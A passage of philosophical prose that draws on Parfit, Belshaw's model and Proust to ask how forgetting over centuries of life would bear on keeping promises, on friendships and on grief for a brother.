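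The Russian, however, has lost his ideals and presumably remembers the promise. Discussing punishment, Parfit says that loss of memory alone does not seem enough to remove a person's guilt, and that changes of character appear more relevant. By the same reasoning, if the playgoer keeps her values and knows that she made the promise, forgetting the occasion is a poor excuse for breaking it. The couple would have more trouble working out what the promise meant. If the house became unsafe, neither of them could recall whether she had that possibility in mind, so people who forgot in this way would probably want their promises in writing.

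Forgetting could do more harm to friendships. Friends who keep seeing each other would always share about fifty years of memories, which is more than most friends have now. They would forget how they met, but they would still have plenty to talk about. The main loss would be memories of people who had died or moved away. After fifty years the playgoer would know that she had loved her brother, but she would not remember anything that made her love him.

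She might not mind by then, but that is part of what she dreads now. Parfit quotes a passage in which Proust's narrator imagines being parted from his friends. The narrator fears the grief, and fears even more that one day he will not feel it. He calls this a death of the self, followed by a resurrection as somebody else. In Belshaw's model, that change is certain and its timing is roughly known. Our playgoer therefore has good reason to want the next several decades, when she will remember most of the people she now loves. To want the centuries after that, she would have to want a life in which she loved other people and knew her brother only by name.
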